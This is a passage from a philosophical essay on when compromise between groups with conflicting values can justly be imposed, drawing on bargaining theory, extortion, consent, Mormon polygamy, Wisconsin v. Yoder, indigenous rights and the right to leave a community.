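In an example from Tomasik, two movements are competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to keep Earth's wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end as much of that suffering as they can, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning outright and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each can expect 50 from fighting. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. The welfarists could offer to remove only 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. If each side rates that settlement at 60, both do better by accepting it than by fighting.

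The argument works even if neither side cares about the other's values. The numbers also leave out the damage done by fighting, which destroys lives, farmland and libraries that every side would have liked to keep. If that damage lowered each side's result by 20, each would be choosing between 60 from a compromise and 30 from fighting.

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why rivals may fight even when a settlement would be better for all of them. They may hide their weaknesses and so disagree about who would win, they may not trust each other to keep an agreement once the balance of power shifts, or they may want something they cannot divide. An outsider strong enough to enforce the terms can solve the problem of trust, and may then give both sides a peace they wanted but could not arrange for themselves.

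The Bosnian war killed about 100,000 people. It ended in 1995 after NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces and American diplomats pressed the region's presidents to settle. Serbia's president negotiated for the Bosnian Serbs, whose leaders objected to the terms. Alija Izetbegović, the Bosnian president, told his people that the peace might not be just but was more just than continuing the war.

Refusing a settlement also imposes continued war on other people. A commander who fights on decides for his conscripts and for the villagers in his army's path, few of whom agreed to the war. If nobody may impose terms on him, his veto over peace gives him power over everyone the fighting will kill.

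This is a powerful case against fighting, but many different settlements are better than a war, and it does not choose between them.

### Better than war, or better than living apart?

Imagine a valley where farmers, traders and herders disagree about how people should live. They can live apart under their own laws, fight, or come under a single law that turns most of the pasture into fields and market towns. The numbers are invented:

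| Outcome | Farmers | Traders | Herders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living apart | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| War | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Single law, imposed | 10 | 8 | 3 | 21 |
| Single law, and the farmers give the herders 3.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 21 |

All three groups do better under the single law than at war, so the law is a Pareto improvement over war. Compared with living apart, the farmers gain 4 and the traders gain 2, but the herders lose 3. The law is then only a potential Pareto improvement, meaning the winners could compensate the losers and still gain. If the farmers give the herders 3.5, every group does better than it would apart, and all of them could accept the law.

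The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed this test in 1939. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, tariffs that had kept grain expensive. Landlords lost from the repeal, but the rest of the country gained enough to compensate them, and Kaldor thought economists could recommend it without deciding whether the landlords should be compensated. Sen objected that such tests are either redundant or unconvincing. They are redundant if the winners pay compensation, because the change is then an ordinary Pareto improvement, and unconvincing if the winners don't, because the herders are still worse off even though the farmers could have paid them.

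The comparison with war requires only that each group judge its own position. Adding up the totals requires a common scale for everyone's utility. The transfer also requires that the farmers can pass utility to the herders without loss, so that the 3.5 they lose is 3.5 that the herders gain. In practice, some of it may be lost. The farmers can give up at most 4 before they too would rather live apart, and the herders need at least 3. So the farmers can compensate the herders only if at least three-quarters of what they give up reaches the herders. If the traders also contribute their gain of 2, half is enough.

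Tomasik notes that offering people money for something they hold sacred can make them less willing to give it up, though they may trade it for a concession on something the other side holds sacred. If the herders' ancestors are buried in the pasture, grain may be worthless to them as compensation, but a promise never to plough the graves might persuade them.

### Choosing the baseline by threatening war

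A group that can start a war has some power to choose the baseline against which its terms are judged. Suppose all three groups are living apart in peace, and the farmers announce that they will attack unless everyone accepts the law. The herders would get 3 under the law and 2 in a war, so they give in. The farmers could demand far more. If they can divide the total of 21 as they like, they could take 16.8 and leave the others 2.1 each, and this too would be a Pareto improvement on war.

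*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, describes a simpler case. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If he pays, she has $11,000 and he has $9,000. If she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. Both are better off if he pays than if she presses the button, but paying still leaves him $1,000 poorer than before the threat.

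Bob may doubt that Alice would spend $500 out of spite, and the herders may doubt that the farmers would give up 6 to get 2. Such threats work best when the person making them can commit to carrying them out, so extorters have a reason to limit their own ability to back down.

Nozick proposed distinguishing such deals from ordinary trade by whether the person paying would be better off if the other party had nothing to do with them. A shopper would be worse off, but a shopkeeper who pays a gangster not to burn down his shop would be better off. A similar idea appears in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI. If Bob cares about animals and Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed, whether or not he pays her to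 refrain.

This test identifies extortion, but it also counts policing as extortion, since a burglar would be better off if the police left him alone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists criminal prosecution among the "legitimate" threats that are hard to distinguish from extortion. To tell them apart, we have to ask whether the threatened party was entitled to what he stands to lose. The burglar was not, and the Babyeaters were not either if their children have a right to live. The herders were harming nobody, so the farmers cannot judge their own terms against a war they themselves threatened to start.

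An outsider who did not cause the war has a better case for imposing terms, because the herders would get 2 if he stayed away. But a peacekeeper strong enough to impose the single law could probably keep the groups apart or make the farmers pay the 3.5. The prospect of war justifies his stepping in, but he still needs another reason for choosing terms that leave the herders with 3.

### Gold on the island

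In a 1999 article on whether creating a child can wrong it, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagined a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a nearby island. He cannot communicate with them, so he drops gold cubes worth $5 million each from a plane. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and agrees he is better off overall. He is not sure he would have accepted the risk if someone had asked him first, and Shiffrin thinks the rich man has wronged him.

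Shiffrin contrasts the rich man with a rescuer who breaks an unconscious person's arm while saving her from something worse. The rescuer does no wrong, because he injures her to prevent a greater harm. The rich man injures someone to give him a "pure benefit", a good that does not save the recipient from harm. In her view, a pure benefit does not excuse an injury the victim has not consented to, even if the benefit is much larger.

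If the valley is already at war, an outsider who imposes the single law resembles the rescuer. If the groups are living apart in peace, he resembles the man in the plane, and even the traders may have a complaint. Their utility rises from 6 to 8, but suppose they gain 4 from richer markets and lose 2 because the law bans their religious festivals. They come out ahead, as the injured man did, but nobody asked whether they wanted to give up the festivals to become richer.

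A consequentialist can reply that the example is persuasive because of details that a defender of compromise need not accept. The gold could have killed someone, and the islanders were not in need. If they had been poor and without a doctor, the same cubes might have saved their children, and few people would then object to a small risk of a broken arm. Whether an act confers a benefit or prevents a harm also depends on how badly off people were to begin with. This reply is convincing when the people who benefit are desperate, but less so when they were living tolerably well and someone could have asked for their consent, since the rich man's best excuse is that he had no way to ask.

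### Compensation without permission

Nozick thought of a person's rights as a boundary around her, and asked whether others may cross it without permission if they compensate her fully afterwards. Full compensation leaves her as well off as if the crossing had not happened. For the herders, that is a transfer of 3, which returns them to 6. The farmers and traders then keep the whole gain. If the farmers had needed permission, the herders could have bargained for a share of that gain, so a rule that allows crossings with compensation lets the stronger party give the other no more than enough to make up its loss.

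Nozick also argued that if anyone could break your arm as long as he paid you afterwards, you would live in fear of assault. Victims would receive money, but nobody would compensate the people who had only been afraid. He did allow some boundary crossings without prior consent, with compensation, where people do not fear them and agreeing in advance would be impossible or too expensive.

Consequentialists can accept both points and count fear among the harms. They can also argue that requiring permission lets the last people to agree hold out for large concessions, as they can under Buchanan and Tullock's unanimity rule. This is why states force landowners to sell when a railway needs their fields. The railway is a good precedent for compulsory purchase at a generous price, after a real attempt to buy. It is a weaker precedent for laws that forbid someone's religion or alter someone's mind,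 because there may be no payment large enough to make up for what the person has lost.

### Separate lives

The single law raises the valley's total from 18 to 21, but the herders lose 3 while others gain 6. Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons, because it treats a society's gains and losses as if they all belonged to one individual. A man who accepts pain at the dentist is compensated by having healthier teeth later, but the herders are not compensated by other people's gains.

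The consequentialist answers that the farmers and traders are separate people too. If the valley stays divided to spare the herders, the farmers go without 4 and the traders without 2, and the fact that the herders are separate people does not mean that only their loss matters. Many consequentialists also give extra weight to those who have least. One way is to multiply the three groups' utilities instead of adding them, which gives 216 for living apart, 240 for the imposed law, and 338 for the law with the transfer. Judged only by how the worst-off group fares, the imposed law is worse than living apart, but the law with the transfer is better than both.

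The answer shows that the herders do not automatically have a veto. It also makes the imposed law harder to justify without the transfer, because anyone who gives even a little extra weight to the worse off will want the farmers to pay. The objection is weakest when war is the only alternative, because the herders then lose nothing for the others' sake.

### Too rotten even for peace

The philosopher Avishai Margalit argued in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) that people should often give up some justice for the sake of peace, but that some agreements are wrong whatever they achieve. He called a compromise rotten if it sets up or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat people as human beings. His examples include the bargain over slavery in the American constitution of 1787, which obliged free states to hand back people who had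 escaped.

This objection is to the content of the terms, so it applies even if everyone who negotiated them agreed. The enslaved had no part in the negotiations. A table of utilities like the valley's can hide the problem, because the herders' 3 might stand for poorer grazing or for forced labour, and the people who suffer most may be left out of the table. A peace that let the Babyeaters keep eating conscious children would be rotten by the same standard, if the children count as people.

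A consequentialist can ask what refusal would have achieved in 1787. Without the bargain, the southern states might have formed their own country, with nobody in its government to oppose slavery. A refusal that starts a war and leaves the victims no better off may do little except spare the refuser from taking part in the wrong. Margalit's rule seems most defensible as a limit on what a settlement may require people to do. The northern states could have declined to go to war over slavery without promising to return people who escaped it. That promise made them help maintain the regime, which is much harder to excuse than failing to overthrow it.

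### Trading instead of imposing

A voluntary deal would avoid several of these objections. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that people can make because their moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. He agrees to stop eating meat if she gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better, and either can end it at any time.

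People with opposite views can trade too. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another plans to give the same amount to a campaign against it, they can agree to send the money to Oxfam instead. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to cancel out Republican and Democratic donations in this way, but it closed before it made any trades. Its founder had asked the American election regulator for legal advice, and the commissioners split three to three.

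Ord's baseline is what will happen if the parties do not trade. Even if an option cannot be made better for one party without making it worse for another, it may leave one of them worse off than the baseline. That party will refuse it if the trade is voluntary. In the valley, the herders would turn down 10, 8 and 3, but could accept 6.5, 8 and 6.5 after a side payment. When people cannot find a deal that suits everybody, Ord suggests side payments like this one, or a coin toss to decide whose project they will all work on.

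Agreement between the parties does not protect everyone, because a trade that is better by their standards may be worse by other people's. Trades can also encourage small-scale extortion. Someone who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Each party must also trust that the other is keeping the bargain and would not have done the same thing anyway. Paul might have been about to give up meat already, and Victoria has no sure way to find out.

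### Where trade yields little

The gains from trade depend on what the parties want. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought imagines that most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it cared about. Groups can also share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise.

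Trade is much less rewarding when both sides always want more of the same resources but for different uses. If two such parties each control a galaxy, even an ideal trade can only about double what each gets, according to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). For example, people who care equally about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

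The same essay describes a case in which voluntary deals fail even though everyone would gain from them. A million people each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy used for her own private project a thousand times as much as a galaxy used for a good they all want, such as a galaxy of flourishing people. If they all pursue their private projects, each gets a value of 1. If they all build the shared good, each gets 1,000, because there are a million galaxies of it, each worth a thousandth as much to her. But each would do better still if everyone except her built the shared good. A contract that takes effect only if all million sign will fail if one person refuses, while under a contract that needs only 90 per cent, everyone would prefer to be among the other 10 per cent. Someone might even alter her own mind to stop wanting the shared good, so that nobody would ask her to contribute.

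Forethought therefore favours, for now, governments that tax people and spend the money on what they vote for. This is a better argument for imposing terms than any drawn from the comparison with war, because the people who pay would gain by their own standards. But it applies only to those who share the aim. Forethought admits that a minority may have to pay for goods it does not care about, and those people lose. They can be hard to tell apart from free riders, who have an incentive to say they never wanted the goods.

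Threats could undo much of what trade achieves. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought argues that if terrible things count for more than good things, threats carried out with even a small share of the world's resources could cancel most of the value of everything else. Scrupulous groups may be less willing to make threats and so lose resources to groups that do make them. A law against threats might help, but Forethought doubts that every group would accept one or that it would last.

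### Does strength earn a bigger share?

Tomasik acknowledges that compromises between rivals are weighted by power, and that "might makes right". A side that expects 80 from fighting will not accept 70 for stopping. In his example, if the welfarists get a utility of *a*, the ecologists can get at most *d* = 100 − *a*²/100. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. Tomasik applies a rule devised by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the settlement with the highest product of the two sides' gains over fighting, here (*a* − 20)(*d* − 80). This gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. With even odds, it would give them about 61 and 63.

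On these figures, Nash's rule gives the stronger side more than is needed to secure peace. The ecologists will stop fighting for anything above 80, and at that level the welfarists could have almost 45. A settlement that gave the welfarists 44 would therefore still be better than war for both sides. Anyone who prefers to give the welfarists 34 and the ecologists 88 needs a principle for dividing the gains from peace, because the ecologists would stop fighting for less. A mediator might leave the stronger side some margin as a precaution, in case it overestimates its chances, but this would not mean that the stronger side deserves more.

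When both sides fear losing everything, the stronger side may accept a much smaller share than its odds of winning suggest. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of using advanced AI to dominate the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, this gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, the square root of 10,000 × 1. An even split would give each country 5,000 units. Even a country with a 92 per cent chance of winning would prefer that split to the gamble.

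Such a deal has to be made early and has to last. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has little reason to share. If the two renegotiate, the new terms will reflect the new balance of power, so each may race to be stronger by then, and the agreement could collapse. Forethought considers having the countries jointly build an AI-run force to enforce the original terms against either of them. It also suggests an arbiter who could cancel a deal if one party had badly misjudged it on the evidence available at the time. These safeguards would protect a weaker party that had agreed to the deal, but they would not give a party that hadn't agreed a reason to accept it.

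Weighting by power also leaves out people who have none. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that when fewer people hold power, fewer systems of value are likely to shape the future. Tomasik imagines Farmer Joe, who thinks that Black Americans should be slaves. A power-weighted compromise would give Joe almost nothing today, since nearly everyone with power opposes slavery. In Virginia in 1750, the same rule would have given slaveholders almost everything they wanted. A mediator who ended a slave revolt on those terms might have saved many lives, but the only reason for the terms would have been the slaveholders' strength, and Margalit would have called the peace rotten.

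## How are existing groups with different values treated?

Small groups whose values the majority rejects seldom have much power, so a compromise weighted by power would give them almost nothing. Liberal states have often given them more, by letting them live under their own rules within limits. States have also forced some of these groups to change. These groups are real, unlike the Babyeaters, so there are records of what they asked for, who spoke for them and what their descendants came to think.

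### Mill and the Mormons

In the early 1840s members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (Mormons) began to practise plural marriage, in which one man marries several women. A mob killed the church's founder, Joseph Smith, and his followers had to leave their homes and settle in the desert of Utah. Many people in Britain said openly that it would be right to send an expedition to make them conform.

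In *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, a chapter of *On Liberty*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill (1859) wrote that he detested polygamy. He thought it violated his principle of liberty because it bound women to husbands who owed them less in return. But he also thought that Mormon women entered these marriages as voluntarily as other women entered ordinary ones. He reasoned that if a society teaches women that marriage is the one thing they need, some will prefer sharing a husband to having none.

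Mill concluded that the Mormons could live under whatever laws they liked, provided they attacked nobody and let anyone dissatisfied leave. He thought outsiders should not intervene unless those who suffered under the laws asked other communities for help. When a writer of the time proposed a "civilizade", a crusade to civilise the Mormons, Mill replied that he knew of no right to force another community to be civilised, but that opponents could send missionaries.

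Mill supported this with examples meant to make his English readers uncomfortable. Muslims find eating pork disgusting, and most Spaniards of his day thought Protestant worship insulted God. If the English could ban polygamy because it revolted them, a Muslim majority could ban pork for the same reason, unless the English were prepared to claim that being right entitled them to persecute others. Mill also denied that a person's attachment to his own beliefs and a neighbour's offence at them deserve equal weight, which is an early version of the argument for discounting meddling preferences.

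Mill's condition about appeals for help is hard to apply, because people who keep quiet may be either content or afraid. Some Mormon women did ask for help. Ann Eliza Young left Brigham Young, the church's second president, in 1873 and toured the country lecturing against polygamy. But others organised "indignation meetings" against the laws meant to rescue them, as the University of Utah's *Response to Anti-Polygamy Legislation* describes, and their newspaper called those laws wicked and cruel. Mill does not say what outsiders should do when the supposed victims disagree. One answer is to help those who ask, for example with shelter and a divorce, and to leave the others' marriages alone.

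Mill was also less tolerant than this chapter suggests. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and elsewhere in *On Liberty* he allowed despotic rule over peoples he considered barbarous, if it aimed at their improvement. Someone has to decide which peoples count as barbarous, and an empire's rulers are not impartial judges of that.

### How the United States ended polygamy

Congress outlawed bigamy in the territories in 1862. According to Teaching American History's *Reynolds v. United States*, an edition of the Supreme Court's 1879 ruling, the prominent Mormon George Reynolds let his second marriage become a test case. He argued that the Constitution's guarantee of religious freedom protected him, since his church taught that men had a duty to practise polygamy if they could. The Court unanimously ruled against him, holding that Congress may legislate against actions but not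 opinions. It reasoned that the state could stop a believer from carrying out a human sacrifice or a widow from burning herself on her husband's pyre, and that excusing Reynolds because of his religion would make every citizen "a law unto himself".

The comparison shows that religious belief cannot excuse everything, but it does not show that polygamy is comparable to human sacrifice, since a second wife may have agreed to her marriage and the victim of a sacrifice has usually not agreed to it. The Court tried to show that polygamy was harmful by noting that northern and western Europeans had always found it odious, and by citing the jurist Francis Lieber, who thought that it led to despotism. Miami University's *Reynolds v United States* (2024), an annotated version of the ruling, traces this claim to an 1839 textbook and connects it with Lieber's belief in white superiority. Much of the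 Court's case therefore rested on the kind of disgust that Mill had refused to accept as a reason.

Many Mormons continued to enter plural marriages in defiance of the law, and Congress made the penalties harsher. An act of 1882 punished a man who lived with more than one wife with six months in prison and a $300 fine. Convicted polygamists also lost the vote, and people who professed a belief in polygamy could not sit on juries in polygamy cases, according to the Utah Education Network. In 1887 Congress dissolved the church as a corporation and ordered the seizure of its property above $50,000. The same act took the vote away from all Utah women, including those the campaign was meant to free, according to the New-York Historical Society. Utah was still a territory, so its residents had no voting representative in the Congress that passed these laws.

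In *The Manifesto and the End of Plural Marriage*, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2016) recounts that most of its senior leaders were in hiding or in prison between 1885 and 1889. In May 1890 the Supreme Court upheld the seizure of church property. That September the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, issued a manifesto advising members to obey the law, and a church conference accepted it in October. A newspaper reported that the vote was unanimous, though some abstained. One plural wife felt "dense darkness" at the thought of husbands abandoning their families, while others felt "great relief".

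*Official Declaration 1* reprints the manifesto with an 1891 address in which Woodruff asked members whether it was wiser to keep practicing polygamy and lose their temples, their property and their leaders' freedom, or to give it up. He added that these losses would have ended the practice anyway, and insisted that he would have let the temples go and gone to prison himself if God had not commanded otherwise. EBSCO's *Mormon Church Renounces Polygamy* describes the manifesto as an expedient that did not retract the belief. On either account, the government's threats were part of the reason for it, since Woodruff's revelation showed him what would happen if the church held out. The members expressly consented by vote, but like Akon when he accepted the Superhappies' terms, they faced a power they could not resist.

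The belief changed later. New plural marriages continued on a small scale, mostly in Mexico, and make up 25 of the 315 marriages in one church ledger covering 1890 to 1903. From 1904 the church expelled people who entered new ones. Forethought cites the case as an example of outside pressure changing moral opinion, because most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their disapproval is weak evidence that the pressure was justified, because people who rejected the change often left or were expelled, while those who remained brought up their children to accept it. Some of those who left or were expelled founded breakaway groups.

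Mill mentions a gentler example in a footnote. The Parsees, Zoroastrians who fled from Persia to western India, won toleration from Hindu rulers by giving up beef and later from Muslim rulers by giving up pork. Their religion required neither restriction, but both became customs. The Parsees made these modest concessions when asking for refuge, whereas the Mormons, who had already moved to a desert to avoid their neighbours, had to give up what they believed was a commandment from God.

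### The Amish and their children

The Amish, who descend from a sixteenth-century Swiss Protestant movement, live mainly by farming and keep apart from modern life. They accept school up to the eighth grade because children must be able to read the Bible and deal with outsiders, but they think high school teaches competition and worldly ambition. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Jonas Yoder and two other fathers kept their 14- and 15-year-old children at home, and a court fined them $5 each. Before the trial, Wisconsin's superintendent had refused their lawyer's proposal to adopt a compromise already used in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers spent three hours a week at an Amish vocational school and worked at home the rest of the time.

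In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Amish fathers who had refused to send their children to high school. It held that a state could override a sincere religious practice only for an interest of the highest order that it could not serve in another way. An expert on Amish life had testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the Amish community. The law would have given the children one or two more years of schooling, when they were already learning a trade. Wisconsin argued that some of them would leave the Amish and be unprepared. The Court called this speculative because nobody had shown that those who left became a burden on others.

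Justice Byron White agreed with the result but found the case close. He noted that many children left the Amish community, and that some might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists. He thought the state had a legitimate interest in giving them a choice, and would have voted differently if the Amish had rejected school altogether.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the exemption let parents impose their religion on their children without asking them. He accepted the exemption for Yoder's daughter Frieda, aged 15, because she had testified that her own beliefs kept her out of school. The other two children had not testified, and he wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear them. He thought it would be practical to ask every school-age Amish child in the state, since by one count there were only 256. The majority replied that the parents were the ones on trial and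 that nothing suggested the children disagreed with them.

That was true of the evidence, but nobody had looked for disagreement. Even if the courts had asked, a child whose father was on trial might have found it hard to speak against him. Still, the majority reasonably feared that two years of high school would go a long way towards deciding a child's religion. Two years on an Amish farm would do so as well, so the state could not be neutral whichever way it decided.

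The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an "open future", so adults should not close off important choices before children can make them. No upbringing leaves every option open, but the idea supports giving children at least enough education to live elsewhere. Unlike most communities, the Amish also ask for actual consent. They baptise people in late adolescence, and a person takes on the full obligations of membership only then. Douglas cited estimates that between 30 and 50 per cent left in some places. These figures show that leaving was possible, but not how much those who left had to give up.

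The exemption was narrow. The Court stressed that the Amish had lived this way for three centuries, supported themselves and obeyed the law, and it doubted that many other groups could show the same. It also said that someone like Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond for philosophical reasons, would not qualify. Douglas objected to both points. A new secular commune with the same opinion of high schools would probably have lost, even though its members might have cared just as much about their way of life.

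### Indigenous peoples: consent or consultation?

The Amish accept the authority of the state in most things. Many indigenous peoples never agreed to join the states that govern them, which took much of their land by force or by breaking treaties. In 2007 the United Nations adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples as "a standard of achievement". More than 140 countries voted for it. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four had endorsed it by the end of 2010. The declaration does not bind states as a treaty would.

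Its central idea is free, prior and informed consent. A people should be able to decide without coercion, before the state acts, and with the relevant facts. The articles do not all demand the same thing:

| What the state wants to do | What the declaration requires |
|---|---|
| Relocate a people (article 10) | Consent and agreed compensation, with a right to return where possible |
| Pass laws that may affect a people (article 19) | Consultation in good faith in order to obtain consent |
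| Allow hazardous materials on its land (article 29) | Consent |
| Approve mines, dams or other projects affecting its land (article 32) | Consultation in good faith in order to obtain consent |

Where a state took land without consent, article 28 provides for its return or for fair compensation. A UN Human Rights Council document stresses that consent matters for legislation and restitution as well as for mining and similar projects.

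The phrase "in order to obtain" has caused long disputes over whether a government may go ahead if it holds meetings but fails to win consent. The Canadian Friends Service Committee (2018), a Quaker organisation, argues that a promise only to "seek" consent conflicts with the declaration, and points out that the UN Human Rights Committee has contrasted consent with "mere consultation". James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous peoples, took a middle position in 2009. He thought the declaration gave no general veto, but that the worse a project's effects on a people would be, the stronger the presumption against going ahead without its consent. Article 46 also allows limits on the declaration's rights where strictly necessary to protect other people's rights.

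Canada's Trans Mountain oil pipeline shows that a duty to consult indigenous groups can get them a serious hearing and some changes while leaving the final say with the government. In 2018 a federal court cancelled the government's approval of the pipeline's expansion, partly because officials had recorded indigenous objections without properly responding to them. The government consulted again, changed some conditions and approved the project a second time. Several First Nations still objected, and in 2020 the court ruled that they had no veto. Giving each group a veto would have caused a different problem, because a single group could have blocked a project that most of the 129 indigenous groups it might affect either supported or did not oppose.

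It can also be unclear who speaks for a people. When a company planned a gas pipeline across Wet'suwet'en land in British Columbia, elected band councils signed agreements with it. Hereditary chiefs refused consent, saying the councils had authority over the reserves but not over the wider territory. The company could claim consent, and the chiefs could dispute it, because the Wet'suwet'en disagreed about who was entitled to give it.

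### Peoples who avoid contact

A few peoples, most of them in the Amazon, have almost no contact with outsiders. For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials tried to win them over with gifts of tools and cloth. Many died as a result, because they had no immunity to influenza or measles. In 1987 Brazil's indigenous agency, FUNAI, changed its policy. Its staff now map the groups' territory, watch it from a distance and try to keep loggers and miners out. They make contact only when a group seeks it or is in serious danger.

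The policy relies on people's conduct rather than their words. People who abandon their camps when strangers approach, or shoot arrows at them, seem to be refusing contact. It is less clear whether they object to contact itself or to the violence they expect from it. In a 2015 editorial in *Science*, the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued that many isolated groups hide because they expect outsiders to kill or enslave them, and might choose contact if they knew this was no longer likely. The groups are also small, and loggers and drug traffickers may reach them before any doctor does. Walker and Hill therefore proposed controlled contact, with interpreters and a long-term medical team. Hill knew the danger from studying the Aché of Paraguay, whose northern population lost more than a third of its members to disease after contact in the 1970s.

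Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, replied that the plan was dangerous and that isolated peoples do well where governments protect their land. Governments that cannot keep miners out are also unlikely to pay for years of medical care in remote forest. This is the strongest objection, because a badly run contact cannot be undone. Walker and Hill are probably right that some groups would want metal tools, medicine or peace with their neighbours if they could have them safely. But this consent is hypothetical, and the arrows are evidence that people have actually refused contact. No one can explain the offer to them without first making contact.

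Waiting for a group to approach avoids some of this difficulty. In 2014 several people came out of the forest near the Envira River in Brazil and described violent attacks, and a FUNAI team treated them for influenza. In February 2025 a young man walked into a riverside settlement in the state of Amazonas and went back to the forest the next day. Waiting protects people less well when outsiders are already invading their land, and loggers, miners and ranchers threaten many uncontacted groups. In an October 2025 report, the campaign group Survival International counted at least 196 such groups in ten countries. It warned that half could be wiped out within ten years if governments and companies did not act, though no one can measure the danger precisely.

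The law has moved unevenly towards leaving isolated peoples alone. In a judgment published in March 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Ecuador responsible for failing to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane, two peoples who live in isolation near oil fields. Six months later, a government commission in Peru rejected a reserve for isolated peoples that indigenous organisations had sought for about two decades. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants killed an American missionary in 2018. In 2025, police arrested another American who had landed there.

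Leaving a people alone also means leaving its individual members alone. If a woman in such a group wanted to escape her husband, nobody outside would know, and she might not know that there was anywhere to go. Outsiders can hardly test Mill's conditions here. The case for isolation depends on the risk that contact would kill her along with everyone else.

### Rawls on societies that are not liberal

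In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls asked which societies a liberal country should tolerate. He imagined representatives of peoples choosing rules for their dealings with one another, without knowing how large or strong their own people was. He thought liberal peoples and some non-liberal peoples would agree on the same rules, including respect for one another's independence.

Rawls called the others decent peoples. Such a society is not aggressive, respects basic human rights, and has judges who sincerely believe that its laws serve a common idea of justice. It need not be democratic, but it must consult its members through groups that represent them, allow dissent and answer objections. Rawls's imaginary example is Kazanistan, a Muslim country where only Muslims may hold high office but people of other religions can worship freely. People who dislike these arrangements must be free to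 emigrate.

Rawls did not want liberal governments to press Kazanistan to become liberal. He even opposed paying it to reform, though he would let private citizens raise money for this. He argued that decent peoples deserve respect and are more likely to reform if they receive it. Outlaw states, which wage aggressive wars or seriously violate human rights, have no claim to that respect. In a footnote he considered a society like the Aztecs', which threatens no one abroad but keeps slaves and sacrifices some of its young. He thought other societies should first try to persuade it and exclude it from cooperation. If that failed and the abuses were grave enough, they could intervene by force.

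The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan objected that Rawls tolerates abroad what he would not accept at home. Peoples, not individuals, choose the rules in Rawls's imaginary agreement, so a Christian in Kazanistan who thinks she should be able to become prime minister has no representative of her own. Rawls could reply that she is free to worship, complain and leave, and that foreign governments are unlikely to improve her position by force. This is a good argument against invasion, but a less convincing one against criticising Kazanistan's laws or helping people there who campaign against them.

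### Freedom to leave

Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, treats the freedom to leave a community as the main safeguard for its members. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as made up of separate communities, none of which has authority over people who no longer accept its rule. A community may be strict, hierarchical or intolerant without needing the state's approval. Its authority rests on its members' acquiescence, which is much weaker than agreement. Members need not have chosen the community or admire its rules, but they must be free to leave.

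Kukathas accepts consequences that most liberals would reject. In an earlier essay he conceded that tolerated communities might leave children illiterate, arrange their marriages or deny them ordinary medical care. He also held that people can be free to leave a community even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. One Hutterite colony, a religious community that owns everything in common, expelled members who had joined another church. They asked for a share of the property they had worked for, but in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada gave them nothing. On Kukathas's view they were free to change their religion, even though they lost everything they had by doing so.

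In a 2002 article on rights of exit, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that the people who most need the right to leave a group are the least able to use it. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger and learn early that obedience is a virtue. A woman in her twenties with several children and no income may have a legal right to leave but little means of doing so. Okin also questioned why she should have to leave. If her religion matters to her and its leaders mistreat her, by leaving she loses both her religion and her family, while the leaders lose very little.

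Okin's earlier essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1997) describes how France quietly let immigrants bring several wives in the 1980s. Officials treated polygamy as part of the immigrants' culture. Reporters eventually interviewed the wives, who said they had barely tolerated polygamy in Africa, where they had no choice, and found it unbearable in crowded French flats. The government then decided to recognise only one wife per man, which left the others' position uncertain. Okin concluded that a state should not negotiate with a group's leaders unless women from the group, especially younger ones, have a real part in the talks.

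Kukathas would answer that someone has to enforce fair treatment inside these communities, and that the state may be more dangerous than their elders. It is harder for a wife to escape a government with power over every village than to escape one village. The American campaign against polygamy supports him, since Congress punished a whole church and disenfranchised the women it claimed to be saving. But it does not show that every kind of help is dangerous. Schooling, shelters, divorce and a share of common property would make it easier to leave without requiring the state to decide which religion or way of life is best.

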